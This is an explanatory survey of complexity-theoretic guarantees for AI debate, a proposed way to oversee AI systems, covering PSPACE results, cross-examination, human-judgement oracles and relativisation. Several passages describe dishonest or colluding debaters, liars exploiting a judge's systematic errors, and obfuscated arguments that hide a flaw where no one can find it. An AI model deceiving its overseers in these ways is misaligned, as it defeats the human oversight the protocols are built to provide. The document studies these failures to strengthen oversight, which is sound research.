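# Complexity-theoretic guarantees for AI debate and the assumptions behind them

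## What a guarantee for AI debate promises, and the theory it uses

AI debate is a proposed way to train and supervise AI systems whose work people cannot check directly. Two AI systems argue about the answer to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or a model that imitates one, decides who won. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed the idea and proved a first theorem about how hard a question a weak judge can settle with the help of strong debaters. Other researchers have added theorems since, the latest in October 2026. These theorems come from computational complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Each theorem gives conditions under which the debater with the right answer can win. Determining whether those conditions hold for a real AI system and a real judge is a separate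 and usually harder problem.

### Where human feedback runs out

Developers train language models partly on human feedback. People rate outputs, and training makes highly rated outputs more likely, so the result can only be as good as the ratings. An output's length alone can make its rating unreliable. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) gives the example of a model that drafts legal contracts. Misplaced commas have cost companies and governments millions, so a rater would have to read every passage of a contract to produce one training label.

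Some outputs are hard to check, even for a patient reader. Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, describe an AI agent that carries out a research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many choices with several plausible options, and it has to follow rules that the task doesn't state. For example, it should not compute hundreds of subgroup statistics and then write up the most surprising one. An expert who reads the finished paper would struggle to tell whether the agent had done this.

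In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on oversight tasks such as spotting deception or an unsafe plan. Committees of three unassisted raters got 62.5 per cent of 3,957 items right. The researchers had picked tasks on which both people and models make mistakes, so this is not a general error rate for human judgement, but those are the tasks where oversight is needed. When raters saw three candidate answers from a model, their overall accuracy hardly changed (61.7 per cent), but on the items that the model alone got wrong it fell from 36.7 to 20.6 per cent. The comparison is observational, but raters seem to have adopted the model's errors. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of AI assessments of teaching videos, experts caught 44 per cent of the errors that the researchers had planted.

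Training can make this worse. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) point out in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* that if a system learns from human approval, the mistakes that survive tend to be the ones reviewers are least likely to catch.

### What debate proposes

Debate gives the judge a second AI system with a reason to expose the first one's errors. Under the rules in the 2018 paper, both debaters see the question and state an answer. They take turns making brief statements, up to a limit, and then the judge picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information. One debater's win is the other's loss. The debaters train by self-play, the method that produced superhuman Go programs.

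Irving and colleagues illustrate this with the choice of a holiday. Alice recommends Alaska. Bob recommends Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, and Bob answers that an expedited service takes two weeks. If Alice now switches to Hawaii, she loses, because Bali was a good enough reply to Alaska. The debate follows a single path through a large tree of possible arguments, so the judge never hears about the beaches or the weather in February. If both debaters are strong, how that path ends is evidence about the whole tree.

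*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) works through a more realistic case from software. One AI system writes a large code change and another reviews it. The reviewer disputes the output of one function, then one step inside that function, then the behaviour of a library that the step calls. They end up disagreeing about which version of the library the production system runs, which a person can look up without understanding the rest of the code.

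All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They treat whether this is true as an empirical question whose answer may vary by setting. The later theorems can be read as attempts to find settings where an exact version of the claim can be proved.

### Problems, proofs and judges

Complexity theory mostly deals with yes-or-no problems. A problem is a family of questions, such as "is this number prime?" asked of every number. Each number is an input, and n is its length in digits. The theory studies how the number of steps needed to solve a problem grows with n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. For n = 100, a method that takes n² steps needs 10,000 of them, while one that takes 2ⁿ steps needs about 10³⁰, too many to run in practice.

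Three classes of problems come up again and again:

- P holds the yes-or-no problems that an algorithm can solve in polynomial time. Testing whether a number is prime is one of them.
- NP holds the problems where every "yes" has a short proof that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, even if finding the proof is hard. "Does this number have a factor between 1 and k?" is an example. Nobody knows a fast way for an ordinary computer to find factors of large numbers, but if somebody supplies one, a single division confirms it.
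- PSPACE holds the problems solvable with an amount of memory that grows polynomially, however long the computation takes. "Are there more than k primes with at most n digits?" belongs here. A computer can go through the numbers one by one and remember only the running count, though it may need longer than the age of the universe.

Each class contains the one before it. Complexity theorists believe that P and NP differ, but nobody has proved it. In November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI released proofs of an algebraic analogue, VP ≠ VNP, on the same day. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) describes this analogue as a "warmup" for P ≠ NP. If P and NP were equal, anyone who could efficiently check an answer could also efficiently find one, and a judge would have less need of debaters.

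Irving and colleagues compare three increasingly powerful methods of supervision to the three classes. A person who can answer the question alone can supervise by giving examples, which corresponds to P. A person who can only recognise a good answer can supervise by rating answers, which corresponds to NP. Debate between players with unlimited computing power reaches PSPACE. They call this an analogy because no practical machine learning system will solve every problem in PSPACE.

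The idea of a weak party checking a strong one is older than AI debate. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) defines an interactive proof as an exchange of messages in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weak verifier that a statement is true. In a standard toy example, a colour-blind verifier holds two balls, and the prover claims that one is red and the other green. The verifier puts the balls behind its back, swaps them or leaves them, then shows them again and asks whether it swapped them. If the colours differ, the prover answers correctly every time. If the balls are identical, the prover can only guess, and its chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is less than one in a million.

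The example has the two properties that every result in this field needs. Completeness means that an honest prover can convince the verifier of a true statement. Soundness means that no prover can convince the verifier of a false statement, except with some small stated probability.

Debate has two provers, and the verifier is the judge, so the definitions change a little. Suppose Alice argues for "yes" and Bob for "no". Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in the 2023 paper, define the two properties by a pair of numbers, c above one half and s below it:

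- Completeness c: if the true answer is "yes", an honest Alice gets the judge to accept with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- Soundness s: if the true answer is "no", an honest Bob keeps the probability that the judge accepts to at most s, whatever Alice does.

Their main protocol for noisy human judgement has c = 3/5 and s = 2/5. Repeating the debate strengthens this guarantee. If the honest side wins each debate with probability 3/5, it wins the majority of 101 independent debates about 98 per cent of the time.

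### The form of the theorems

Stripped of detail, every debate theorem has the same form:

Under a guarantee for AI debate, the honest side wins using a stated amount of resources if the debaters have specified powers, the judge answers correctly, and the question has a specified form.

The theorem proves only that the THEN follows from the IFs. Anyone relying on it has to find all the IFs, since summaries leave some out, and establish them separately. In the slides for a talk on the 2023 paper, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras state informally that, for any problem a probabilistic algorithm solves in T steps, the honest side can win with roughly T log T steps of work and a constant number of human judgements. The theorem in the paper has one more condition, which involves a number K that measures how far the final answer can shift when the human judgements shift slightly. The number of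 judgements grows with K², and K can be as large as T. For a computation of a million steps, the protocol saves human effort only if K is well below a thousand.

Even when a computer has checked a proof, people still need to read the theorem's statement. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, notes that somebody may translate a theorem wrongly into Lean, a widely used proof checker, so that Lean verifies a different theorem from the intended one. The 2023 theorem has a Lean proof, but the constants in it differ from the paper's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues advise readers who are unsure to trust the Lean version.

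An assessor can put six questions to any theorem of this form.

1. How is the question stated? The theorems apply to questions that a definite procedure could settle, step by step, with calls to human judgement along the way. "Do most of the sound studies support this drug?" comes close. "Is this AI system safe?" does not, until somebody writes down the procedure. Some theorems also demand stability, meaning that small errors in the supporting claims cannot change the verdict much.

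2. What can each debater compute? The 2018 theorem gives both debaters unlimited computing power. Real systems have limits, and a strategy that needs 10³⁰ steps is no comfort to an honest debater who has to carry it out.

3. Who is assumed to be honest? Completeness is about an honest Alice and soundness about an honest Bob. If both debaters lie, or if they collude, neither property applies. Chen and colleagues single this assumption out as particularly worrying, and they also object that debate needs two systems of equal ability with the right incentives.

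4. How often may the judge err? Many of the theorems assume a judge who is always right about the small point that reaches them. The 2023 paper allows random noise, but leaves open what happens when judges get certain questions consistently wrong. Debaters in training would have every incentive to steer towards those questions.

5. Does the promise hold for each question, or on average? The soundness theorem for prover-estimator debate is an average over a distribution of questions, whereas Li and colleagues prove theirs for every single question. The difference can be large in practice. An average of 99 per cent over 10,000 questions leaves room for 100 wrong answers, and they could all be about the same dangerous subject.

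6. What does it cost, and who pays? The judge's share can be tiny. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, show that for a computation built from about a million elementary logic operations, the judge needs to read only 23 bits of the debate and its input: 20 to learn where Bob says the error is, and three to check that spot. Alice, meanwhile, has to write out the result of all million operations. It also pays to ask how big a "constant" is. With the constants printed in the 2023 protocol for noisy judgement, one disputed step takes about twenty million human judgements even at K = 1. Proofs like this rarely aim for small constants, so a practical version might need far fewer, but nobody could draw up a budget from the word "constant".

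Proposals also differ on whether the debate still takes place after training. Irving and colleagues would let the trained system state its answer without a debate. In the 2023 proposal, the debate still runs, but without a human, and users trust the answer unless the opponent objects. This uses more computing but keeps a check on the answers.

### The running case: a report with 15,625 basic judgements

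Suppose an AI agent writes a long research report whose main claim is that a certain teaching method improves exam results. The claim rests on five findings, each finding rests on five supports, and so on for six levels. At the bottom are 5⁶ = 15,625 statements simple enough for a person to judge, such as that a particular study assigned its students to groups at random. (Li and colleagues write the general count as qᵈ, for q supports per claim and d levels.) At five minutes a statement, one person would need about 1,300 hours to judge them all, which is well over half a year of full-time work. In a recursive debate, the debaters split a claim into subclaims and continue with just one of them, so after six such choices the judge has a single statement to assess.

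In this report, a claim counts as true if at least three of its five supports are true. Evidence often works this way, since a finding backed by many studies can still hold if a few of them are bad. In a proof with the same structure, by contrast, a claim is true only if all five of its supports are.

One false statement is enough to break the proof, but the report can tolerate many more. Suppose first that every statement at the bottom is true. To overturn the report's main claim, three of the five findings have to fail, three supports have to fail under each of those, and so on down. That takes at least 3⁶ = 729 false statements, nearly 5 per cent of the total, all in the right places.

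But the majority rule protects a report only if it has some margin. If exactly three of the five supports are true at every point, one more false statement under the main claim can make it false, as in the proof. Li and colleagues make the same point with the example of a claim supported by 50 of 99 papers. Bob would have to check all 50, because one bad paper would reverse the majority. A dishonest debater therefore does best with an argument that has no margin, where one false statement among 15,625 is enough to make the main claim false and the opponent has to find it.

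## Debaters with unlimited computing power: why debate reaches PSPACE

In the first debate theorem, Irving and colleagues replace the human judge with a polynomial-time algorithm, H. It takes the question and everything the debaters said and returns true or false. The debaters have unlimited computing power. The theorem is that for every problem in PSPACE, a designer can choose an H and a polynomial number of turns so that the side with the right answer wins under optimal play. The proof uses two older ideas. A logical formula can be treated as a game between two players, and a judge can check a very long computation by repeatedly cutting it in half.

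### One quantifier per turn

With no debaters, H answers the question alone and can solve the problems in P. If Alice can make one statement, x, before H decides, she wins when some x makes H return "true". Logicians write this as ∃x H(q, x), where q is the question and ∃ means "there exists". Her statement serves as the short proof in the definition of NP, so one statement expands the set of problems the judge can decide from P to NP.

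Some questions have no known short proof. Suppose a circuit (a network of simple logic operations) has 100 yes-or-no inputs, and the question is whether a circuit half its size could give the same output on every input. Alice can show H a smaller circuit, but H can't test it on all 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) inputs. If the two circuits ever disagree, Bob names an input where they do, and H runs both on that input. Alice now needs a circuit x that H accepts for every input y Bob could name, written ∃x ∀y H(q, x, y), where ∀ means "for all".

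Each further turn adds a quantifier, ∃ for Alice and ∀ for Bob. Any fixed number of turns gives one level of the polynomial hierarchy. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, the result is PSPACE.

A small formula shows how such a game goes:

∃x ∀y ∃z: (x or y) and (not y or z) and (y or not z)

Alice sets x to true or false, Bob sets y, Alice sets z, and H checks whether all three brackets hold.

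1. Alice sets x to true, which takes care of the first bracket. If she had chosen false, Bob would have set y to false and the first bracket would have failed.
2. Bob sets y. The other two brackets hold only if z equals y, so his one hope is a mismatch.
3. Alice has seen his choice and copies it. All three brackets hold, and she wins whatever Bob did.

The formula is true, which is the same as saying that Alice can always win. If Alice instead has to fix both x and z before Bob picks y, Bob can set y to the opposite of z, and one of the last two brackets fails. The new formula, ∃x ∃z ∀y with the same brackets, is therefore false, and Bob can win whatever Alice plays. In both games H only has to check three brackets. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ ways to fill in the formula, but a debate takes only 100 moves and H still checks one filled-in formula.

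The report on teaching methods describes a similar game. Alice defends the main claim by naming three of its five supports as true, and Bob picks one of the three for her to defend next. If the claim is true, she can name three true supports. If it is false, at most two supports are true, so any three she names include a false one, and Bob picks it. After six rounds the judge checks one statement out of 15,625. The judge sees only one of 729 million possible debates, since each round gives Alice ten choices of three supports and Bob three replies.

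Debate of this kind can't go beyond PSPACE. A machine can work out who wins by trying every line of play in turn, storing only the current line and a few results along it. This may take exponential time, but the memory stays polynomial.

### Cutting a computation in half

The other half of the proof shows that every PSPACE problem can be turned into a game like this. Irving and colleagues cite a textbook theorem for this step. The theorem is based on a halving argument, which they also present as a debate protocol.

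Suppose a program runs for 2²⁰ steps, or 1,048,576. Both debaters agree on what its memory holds at the start. Alice claims to know what it holds at the end, and Bob disagrees. Alice must state what the memory holds after 524,288 steps. Bob then says whether her mistake is in the first half or the second, which narrows the dispute to 524,288 steps. Repeating this on the chosen half narrows the dispute to 1,024 steps after ten rounds and to a single step after twenty. The judge runs that step from the memory Alice described before it and checks whether the result matches the memory she described after it.

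If Alice's first claim is false, at least one half of it is false whichever midpoint she gives, so Bob can pick a false half in each round until the judge checks the last one. If her claim is true, she gives the true midpoint, both halves are true, and Bob has no mistake to point out.

A machine with s bits of memory has at most 2ˢ different states, so it either stops within 2ˢ steps or repeats itself forever. Each round halves the stretch of computation in dispute, so s rounds are enough, with Alice stating about s bits in each. For a machine with 1,000 bits of memory, a debate of roughly a million bits can settle a computation of up to 10³⁰¹ steps. Alice's midpoints are the ∃ moves and Bob's choices of half are the ∀ moves, so the debate is a quantified formula.

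This mathematics comes from *Alternation* (1981), in which Chandra, Kozen and Stockmeyer defined a machine that can branch in two ways. At an existential branch it accepts if at least one continuation accepts, and at a universal branch only if all of them do. They proved that such a machine can solve in polynomial time exactly what an ordinary machine can solve in polynomial memory. Going from memory to alternating time at most squares the number, which is why 1,000 bits became a million above. Lance Fortnow summarized the result on the blog Computational Complexity (2006) as "Space is just alternating time." In 2018, Irving and colleagues added the proposal to train AI systems on the game.

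In their version, both debaters hear everything. Feige and Kilian (1997), in *Making Games Short*, studied a judge who exchanges private messages with each side. One round of private messages is enough to cover PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, the games reach EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time, as Gutoski and Watrous recount in *Quantum Interactive Proofs with Competing Provers*. The extra power comes from secrecy, since the games fall back to PSPACE if the judge's coin flips are public, according to *Class Description*, an online catalogue entry on these games.

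Halving is also limited in practice because it works only for deterministic computations, where each state fixes the next. Suppose the program simulates 1,000 coin tosses, and Alice reports that every toss came up heads. Each step is plausible on its own, so Bob has no faulty step to show the judge, even though the whole run is extremely improbable. Irving and colleagues point out that the theorem still holds if the question specifies the random numbers in advance. But they doubt that real systems could learn the resulting game, especially for chaotic processes, and they leave finding a natural protocol as an open problem.

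### How little the judge has to read

A person might struggle to follow even a polynomial-length debate. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate with 100 statements and a judge who can keep only three in mind at a time. In theory, a judge who checks only small windows of the debate can still decide everything in PSPACE. *Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, works out how small these windows can be. It defines the debate query complexity of a yes-or-no function as the smallest number of bits of the debate and input combined that a judge must read to give the right verdict every time. This measure ignores the length of the debate and assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

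Their main tool is cross-examination. Alice writes out the result of every operation in a circuit, and the judge checks only the operation that Bob disputes. The judge reads at most log₂(size) + 3 bits, where size is the number of operations in the circuit and the 3 bits are the output and two inputs of the disputed operation. This gives the figure of 23 bits for a million operations.

Halving leads to nearly the same count. Bob makes twenty choices between a first and a second half, each of which is one bit, and together they identify a single step among 2²⁰. But Alice states only twenty midpoints in the halving debate, while in cross-examination she has to commit to more than a million values before Bob says anything.

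Alternatively, the debaters can take turns choosing a path through the circuit from its output towards its inputs. The judge then reads at most one bit more than the circuit's depth, which is the number of operations on its longest path. That number is small for shallow circuits, but for a circuit with a million operations and a depth of 1,000, the judge may have to read 1,001 bits, compared with 23 for cross-examination.

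Brown-Cohen and colleagues had already used cross-examination in their 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, where the judge may question separate copies of a debater that cannot communicate with each other. A lying debater has trouble giving consistent answers because each copy answers without knowing what the judge asked the others.

The cross-examination lemma, introduced in 2026, converts a debate whose judge reads the whole transcript into one whose judge reads only a small part of it. Suppose the original debate works and its judge is a circuit of m operations. Alice adds a full record of what that judge would compute from the transcript. Bob points to an operation she got wrong, and a new judge checks only that operation, reading log(m) + 3 bits. If the original judge runs in polynomial time, the new one reads O(log n) bits, meaning at most a constant times log n. Together with the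 2018 theorem, the lemma shows that debates with such judges can decide every problem in PSPACE.

The converse also holds, with a small adjustment. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each one based on the previous answers, can reach at most 2ᵏ different places. If k is a constant times log n, that number is polynomial in n. The debaters can skip every turn that the judge could never read, and a table of polynomial size describes everything the judge might do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the functions with debate query complexity O(log n) are exactly those in PSPACE/poly. The suffix means that the machine also receives an advice string of polynomial length, here the judge's table, which may depend on the length of the input but not on the input itself.

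They also estimate that the judge needs around 20 queries for an input of a million bits, however complex the problem. Strictly, 20 is a lower bound. If any input bit could decide the answer, the judge must be able to reach all million of them, which takes at least log₂(1,000,000), or about 20, bits. Letting the judge flip coins lowers this bound by three at most. The upper bound depends on the size of the original judge's circuit. It is 23 bits for a circuit with a million operations and 43 for one with n² operations, which is a trillion here. In either case, nearly all of the bits specify an address, and the judge does one elementary check.

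Condon, Feigenbaum and colleagues (1995), in *Probabilistically Checkable Debate Systems and Nonapproximability of PSPACE-Hard Functions*, proved that a judge with a few random coin flips can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE while reading a constant number of bits of the debate. A constant is better than log n, but this count leaves out the judge's reading of the input, and the judge may sometimes accept a false claim. The debaters also have to write their moves in an error-correcting code so that a few randomly chosen bits will reveal cheating. A person couldn't make sense of those bits, but could check a disputed operation with two inputs.

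### What the honest debater has to do

These results measure the judge's effort, which is small. In the game with 100 variables, H only has to check the one filled-in formula that the debaters produce, which takes a moment. The theorem is hard to apply because of the debaters' effort. Alice has to know which first move leaves her a winning reply to everything Bob might do. Finding that move by plain search means checking about 10³⁰ filled-in formulas, which would take some 40 trillion years at a billion a second.

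Prime counting has the same imbalance. Alice states how many primes there are below 2³⁰⁰, a 91-digit number, and gives a count for each half of the range. Bob picks the half he says is wrong, and they repeat the process on that half until one number is left. The judge does 300 rounds of simple arithmetic and one primality test. Alice needs about 2¹⁵⁰ steps, or 10⁴⁵, by the best method Irving and colleagues could cite. Bob needs about as many to catch her if she is off by one.

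Both halves of the guarantee require the honest debater to find winning moves. If an honest Alice can't find hers, she may lose while defending a true answer, and if an honest Bob can't find his, a false answer gets through. *AI safety via debate* also assumes that the two are about equally strong, since a much stronger Alice could tell lies that Bob can't refute. Using one model for both roles satisfies that assumption, but it doesn't make either role feasible.

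Nobody has proved that finding the right move takes exponential time, and the case for thinking so got weaker in autumn 2026. The exponential time hypothesis concerned 3-SAT, a version of the formula game in which Alice sets all the variables and Bob has no turn. It held that every algorithm for deciding whether she can win needs time 2ᶜⁿ for n variables and some fixed c above zero. Fortnow reports in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October by giving a faster algorithm. The algorithm doesn't help an actual debater. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it amounts to exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, which includes every input that fits into any computer.

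Settling for nearly perfect play doesn't remove the difficulty either, at least in the worst case. Suppose the formula game is scored by how many brackets Alice can guarantee to make true. Condon and colleagues proved that estimating her best score to within some constant ratio is as hard as any problem in PSPACE. Irving and colleagues accept that no practical system will play optimally. They hope that nearly optimal debaters would still be honest, but call this hope "far from a solid argument".

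Their paper does contain one experiment with near-optimal play, which was possible because the game is tiny. Two debaters see a handwritten digit and claim different answers. They take turns revealing six pixels in total to a judge, an image classifier that sees nothing else. An untrained search program plays both debaters, trying 10,000 continuations for each move. From six random pixels, the judge was right 59.4 per cent of the time. Debate gave the honest side a clear advantage. It won 88.9 per cent of games, or 74.4 per cent if the liar did not have to commit to a digit in advance. Unlike the H of the theorem, this judge makes mistakes, and the successful liars exploited them, mostly by passing off other digits as eights or nines.

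Many useful debates need much less than unlimited computing power. Any computer can rerun a program of 2²⁰ steps, so an honest Bob can compare his own record with Alice's. In the running example, Bob needs to know which of the 15,625 basic statements are true, and the rest is counting. If he can judge one statement, he probably has time to judge them all. But if the report were 60 levels deep instead of six, it would rest on about 10⁴² statements, and the debate would still take only 60 rounds. The theorem applies equally to both reports, though an honest debater could cope with only the shallower one. In the deeper report, a liar could also hide a flaw where nobody can feasibly find it, which is known as the problem of obfuscated arguments.

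### A gain that depends on an open problem

The theorem is impressive only if PSPACE is larger than P, and nobody has proved that it is. If the two were equal, H could settle all these questions alone in polynomial time, and the debaters would add nothing. (In passing, the 2018 paper treats the class of counting problems as strictly smaller than PSPACE, but this is unproved as well.)

The proof of VP ≠ VNP in November 2026 did not establish that P ≠ PSPACE. Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than ordinary ones, so the proof supplies no technique for separating the traditional classes. A proof of P ≠ NP would be enough, because NP lies inside PSPACE. Aaronson wrote on 25 November, in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), that he now feels such a proof "is not far". Eight days later, in Computational Complexity's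 *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), Fortnow stood by his prediction that he won't see one in his lifetime, "by man or machine".

Even a proof that P = NP would not rule out a theoretical advantage for debate. H could then work out Bob's best last reply by itself, making the last turn unnecessary, and could eliminate the earlier turns one by one in the same way. Any debate with a fixed number of turns would therefore collapse to P. If the number of turns grows with the input, however, H's running time could multiply with each turn eliminated, so long debates might still solve problems that H could not solve alone.

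### What "debate equals PSPACE" is worth to an assessor

Assuming that PSPACE is larger than P, the result shows that a polynomial-time judge can get right answers to questions it could not settle alone, while reading very little. This answers, in principle, the objection that a weak judge can only supervise answers it could check by itself. If debate fails in some application, the judge's lack of time is therefore unlikely to be the most fundamental reason.

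A safety argument that cites this theorem still needs to show that the honest debater can find the winning moves for the questions at hand. This takes a line or two if the question is about a program that both debaters can rerun, but it could take up most of the argument if the question depends on a large body of scientific evidence. General results about PSPACE won't make that part shorter.

The theorem also allows the designer to choose the judge, H, after seeing the problem. For the formula game, the designer can pick an H that checks brackets, and for prime counting, one that tests primality. When the judges are people, the designer has to use those who are available. Irving and colleagues infer that above some threshold of judging ability, only the debaters' capacity limits debate, and they leave open whether people are above it. In the running case, H would have to be an algorithm that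 decides whether a study assigned its students at random. Nobody can write that algorithm, so a person has to read the study and make a judgement.

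## Stating the question as a procedure that consults human judgement

A procedure can include steps that need a person's judgement, as long as it specifies when to ask, what to ask, and what to do with the answer. Complexity theorists have long studied such procedures, and most debate theorems since 2023 are about them.

### A procedure with gaps for people to fill

In the model that Brown-Cohen and colleagues set up in 2023, a question comes with a machine, M, and an oracle, O. M is a fixed set of instructions that someone could carry out step by step. O answers yes-or-no questions, called queries, but nobody can inspect how it works. M can query O at any point and gets the answer in one step. For AI systems, M stands for instructions in ordinary language, and O stands for human judgement and other outside sources, such as search results and sensor readings.

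The right answer to a question x is defined as Mᴼ(x), the output M would give if someone ran it to the end and O answered every query. Completeness and soundness both refer to this answer.

In the worked example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to search the literature, drop studies with clear methodological flaws, keep only randomised trials that measured final exams after at least six weeks, and combine the results with a standard statistical model. Most of this is mechanical, but deciding whether a study has a clear flaw requires a query to O. Suppose Alice leaves out a study and states that three quarters of people would call it flawed. If Bob objects, the judge puts that one question to human raters, who don't need to see the rest of the analysis. Alice wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to three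 quarters.

The debaters consult O too, but in their case a query stands for a prediction. A trained model has a good idea of what people would say about a study, and it uses that. Only the judge's queries go to real people, so only those cost human time. The model therefore credits both debaters with accurate predictions of human judgement on every query, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues concede that this may be too generous. (A later section deals with wrong answers from O itself.)

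For the report on teaching methods, O answers the 15,625 basic questions. M is the majority rule, applied 3,906 times to get from those answers to the main claim.

### What the definition takes for granted

All this assumes that a suitable procedure exists, that everyone agrees on it before the debate starts, and that it would give a good answer if anyone had the resources to run it in full.

The question of whether a legal contract is sound can be stated fairly well as a procedure M that consults human judgement. For a contract with 300 clauses, M could query a lawyer about each clause and accept the contract if every clause passes. This M would accept some bad contracts, because two clauses can be fine separately and still contradict each other. A better M also queries the lawyer about every pair of clauses, which adds 44,850 queries. No client would pay a lawyer to answer them all, but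 in a debate the judge still rules on only one disputed clause or pair. The designer can therefore write M as if the lawyer had unlimited time, and the extra work falls on the debaters. Even this M would miss problems that arise only from three clauses together.

Each query also has to make sense by itself. O receives only the text of the query, so if a clause depends on a definition forty pages earlier, M has to include that definition in the query.

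A precise procedure can still be a bad one. Suppose the caffeine trials that lasted six weeks all recruited unusual students. M would output a misleading answer, the honest debater would defend it, and the theorem would still hold. Two researchers with different rules for including studies could get opposite "right" answers, each with a full guarantee. Somebody has to review M by ordinary means before the theorems become relevant.

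### How a single prover can be enough

If M never consults an oracle, the verifier doesn't need a second debater. Adi Shamir proved this in *IP = PSPACE* (1992). IP is the class of problems that have an interactive proof with one prover and a polynomial-time verifier. A single prover can therefore reach the same class as debate, and the verifier doesn't have to assume that the prover is honest.

The proof turns logic into arithmetic by replacing true with 1, false with 0, "x and y" with xy, and "x or y" with x + y − xy. These polynomials agree with the logic when x and y are 0 or 1, but they also have values at other numbers, such as 5 or 7, where the logic is undefined. The verifier uses these extra values to catch lies.

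Suppose the prover claims that "x or y" is true for three of the four possible settings of x and y. All arithmetic is modulo 101, so numbers wrap around to 0 after 100.

1. The prover adds up the polynomial over y = 0 and y = 1 and sends the result, x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3, and they do (1 + 2).
2. The verifier picks a random value for x, say 5. Since 5 + 1 = 6, the prover now has to show that the polynomial with x = 5 adds up to 6 over y = 0 and y = 1.
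3. The prover sends that polynomial, 5 − 4y. Its values at 0 and 1 are 5 and 1, which add up to 6.
4. The verifier picks a random value for y, say 7, and gets 5 − 28 = −23. It then evaluates the original formula at x = 5 and y = 7. That gives 5 + 7 − 35 = −23, so the verifier accepts.

A prover who claimed that all four settings work would have to send a different line in step 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so a verifier who chooses a point at random misses the lie with probability at most 1/101. With n variables there are 2ⁿ settings but only n rounds, and a larger prime makes the chance of error negligible. The full theorem needs additional techniques to handle "for all" and to keep the polynomials small.

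### Why the method fails with a black box

In step 4 the verifier has to evaluate the formula at x = 5 and y = 7, so if the formula contains a query to O, the verifier must ask O about the input (5, 7). In the report on teaching methods, a string of zeros and ones could identify which of the 15,625 statements a person should judge, but a string that contains a 5 and a 7 doesn't identify any statement. The person could make up an answer, but it would be very unlikely to fit the polynomial.

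A theorem relativises if it stays true when every party can consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. IP = PSPACE does not relativise. According to *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications* (2026), even coNP has no interactive proofs relative to a random oracle, a black box whose answers are coin tosses fixed in advance. coNP is the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a short proof, and as far as anyone knows it is a small part of PSPACE.

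The 2018 debate theorem relativises. The debaters in the formula game choose only zeros and ones, so any query to O in a bracket is a real question that a person can answer, and the proof works unchanged.

### One changed answer among thousands

For ordinary computations of t steps, cryptographic proofs exist that a verifier can check in time that grows like a power of log t. Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2024) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* that this is not always possible when the computation uses a random oracle ("ROM" is the random oracle model). For some t-step computations of this kind, the verifier's queries must grow in proportion to t, so a single prover can save the verifier almost no work. This holds even if the two sides may exchange many messages, and even if the verifier only has to resist cheating provers with limited computing power.

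A question that depends on every answer, such as whether the number of true statements among the 15,625 is odd, illustrates the idea of the proof. Suppose the number is odd and an honest prover convinces the verifier of this. If one answer, chosen at random, then changes, the number becomes even. A cheating prover can still run the honest prover's program with the old answer in place of the new one, and so send the same messages as before. A verifier that checks 150 of the 15,625 answers has about a 1 per cent chance of checking the changed one. Otherwise, the messages and the answers it checks are the same as before, so it accepts the false claim that the number is odd.

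This attack fails when there is a second debater, Bob. He searches through all the answers so that the judge doesn't have to, and names the changed statement. The judge then asks one question, and Alice loses.

### Must a useful result relativise?

In 2025 the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, including Irving, proposed a rule of thumb that "an interactive proof result must relativize" to be relevant to AI safety (quoted by Chen and colleagues). The reasoning is that the verifier in AI oversight is usually a person, and nobody can write a person's judgement as a formula and evaluate it at a number such as 5.

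The rule seems right for steps that need human judgement, but many tasks are partly or wholly ordinary computation. If an AI system claims that a program produced a certain output, a proof system that does not relativise can check the claim, and blockchains already use such systems. The 3,906 majority votes in the running case are also ordinary computation, once somebody has supplied the basic judgements.

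A random oracle is also a pessimistic model of human judgement, because its answers have no pattern. Someone who considers one trial well randomised will probably say the same of a near copy. The impossibility proof changes one answer without changing any other, which may seldom be possible with real judgement. IP still equals PSPACE relative to some oracles, including one constructed in *Quantum Advantage has Few Complexity Implications*. To exploit patterns in human judgement, however, a protocol designer would have to state them precisely enough to prove something from them.

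It is also unclear how much follows from passing the test. *A Relativizing MIP for BQP* (Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) suggests relativisation as a proxy for the prover's efficiency. It proves that several provers can convince an ordinary verifier of the result of any efficient quantum computation, relative to every classical oracle. Whether one prover can do so is wide open. Relativisation does not guarantee efficiency in debate, since the 2018 theorem relativises but its honest debater may need 10³⁰ steps. The rule is best used to reject theorems about human judgement, because a theorem that passes may still be useless in practice.

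### Replacing the opponent with a margin for error

Chen and colleagues, who distrust the assumption that one debater is honest, published a way to do without the second debater in July 2026. In its place they put a condition on the question. A computation is ε-robust if its output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. (If a wrong answer leads M to ask a different question later, the true answer to that new question counts as correct.)

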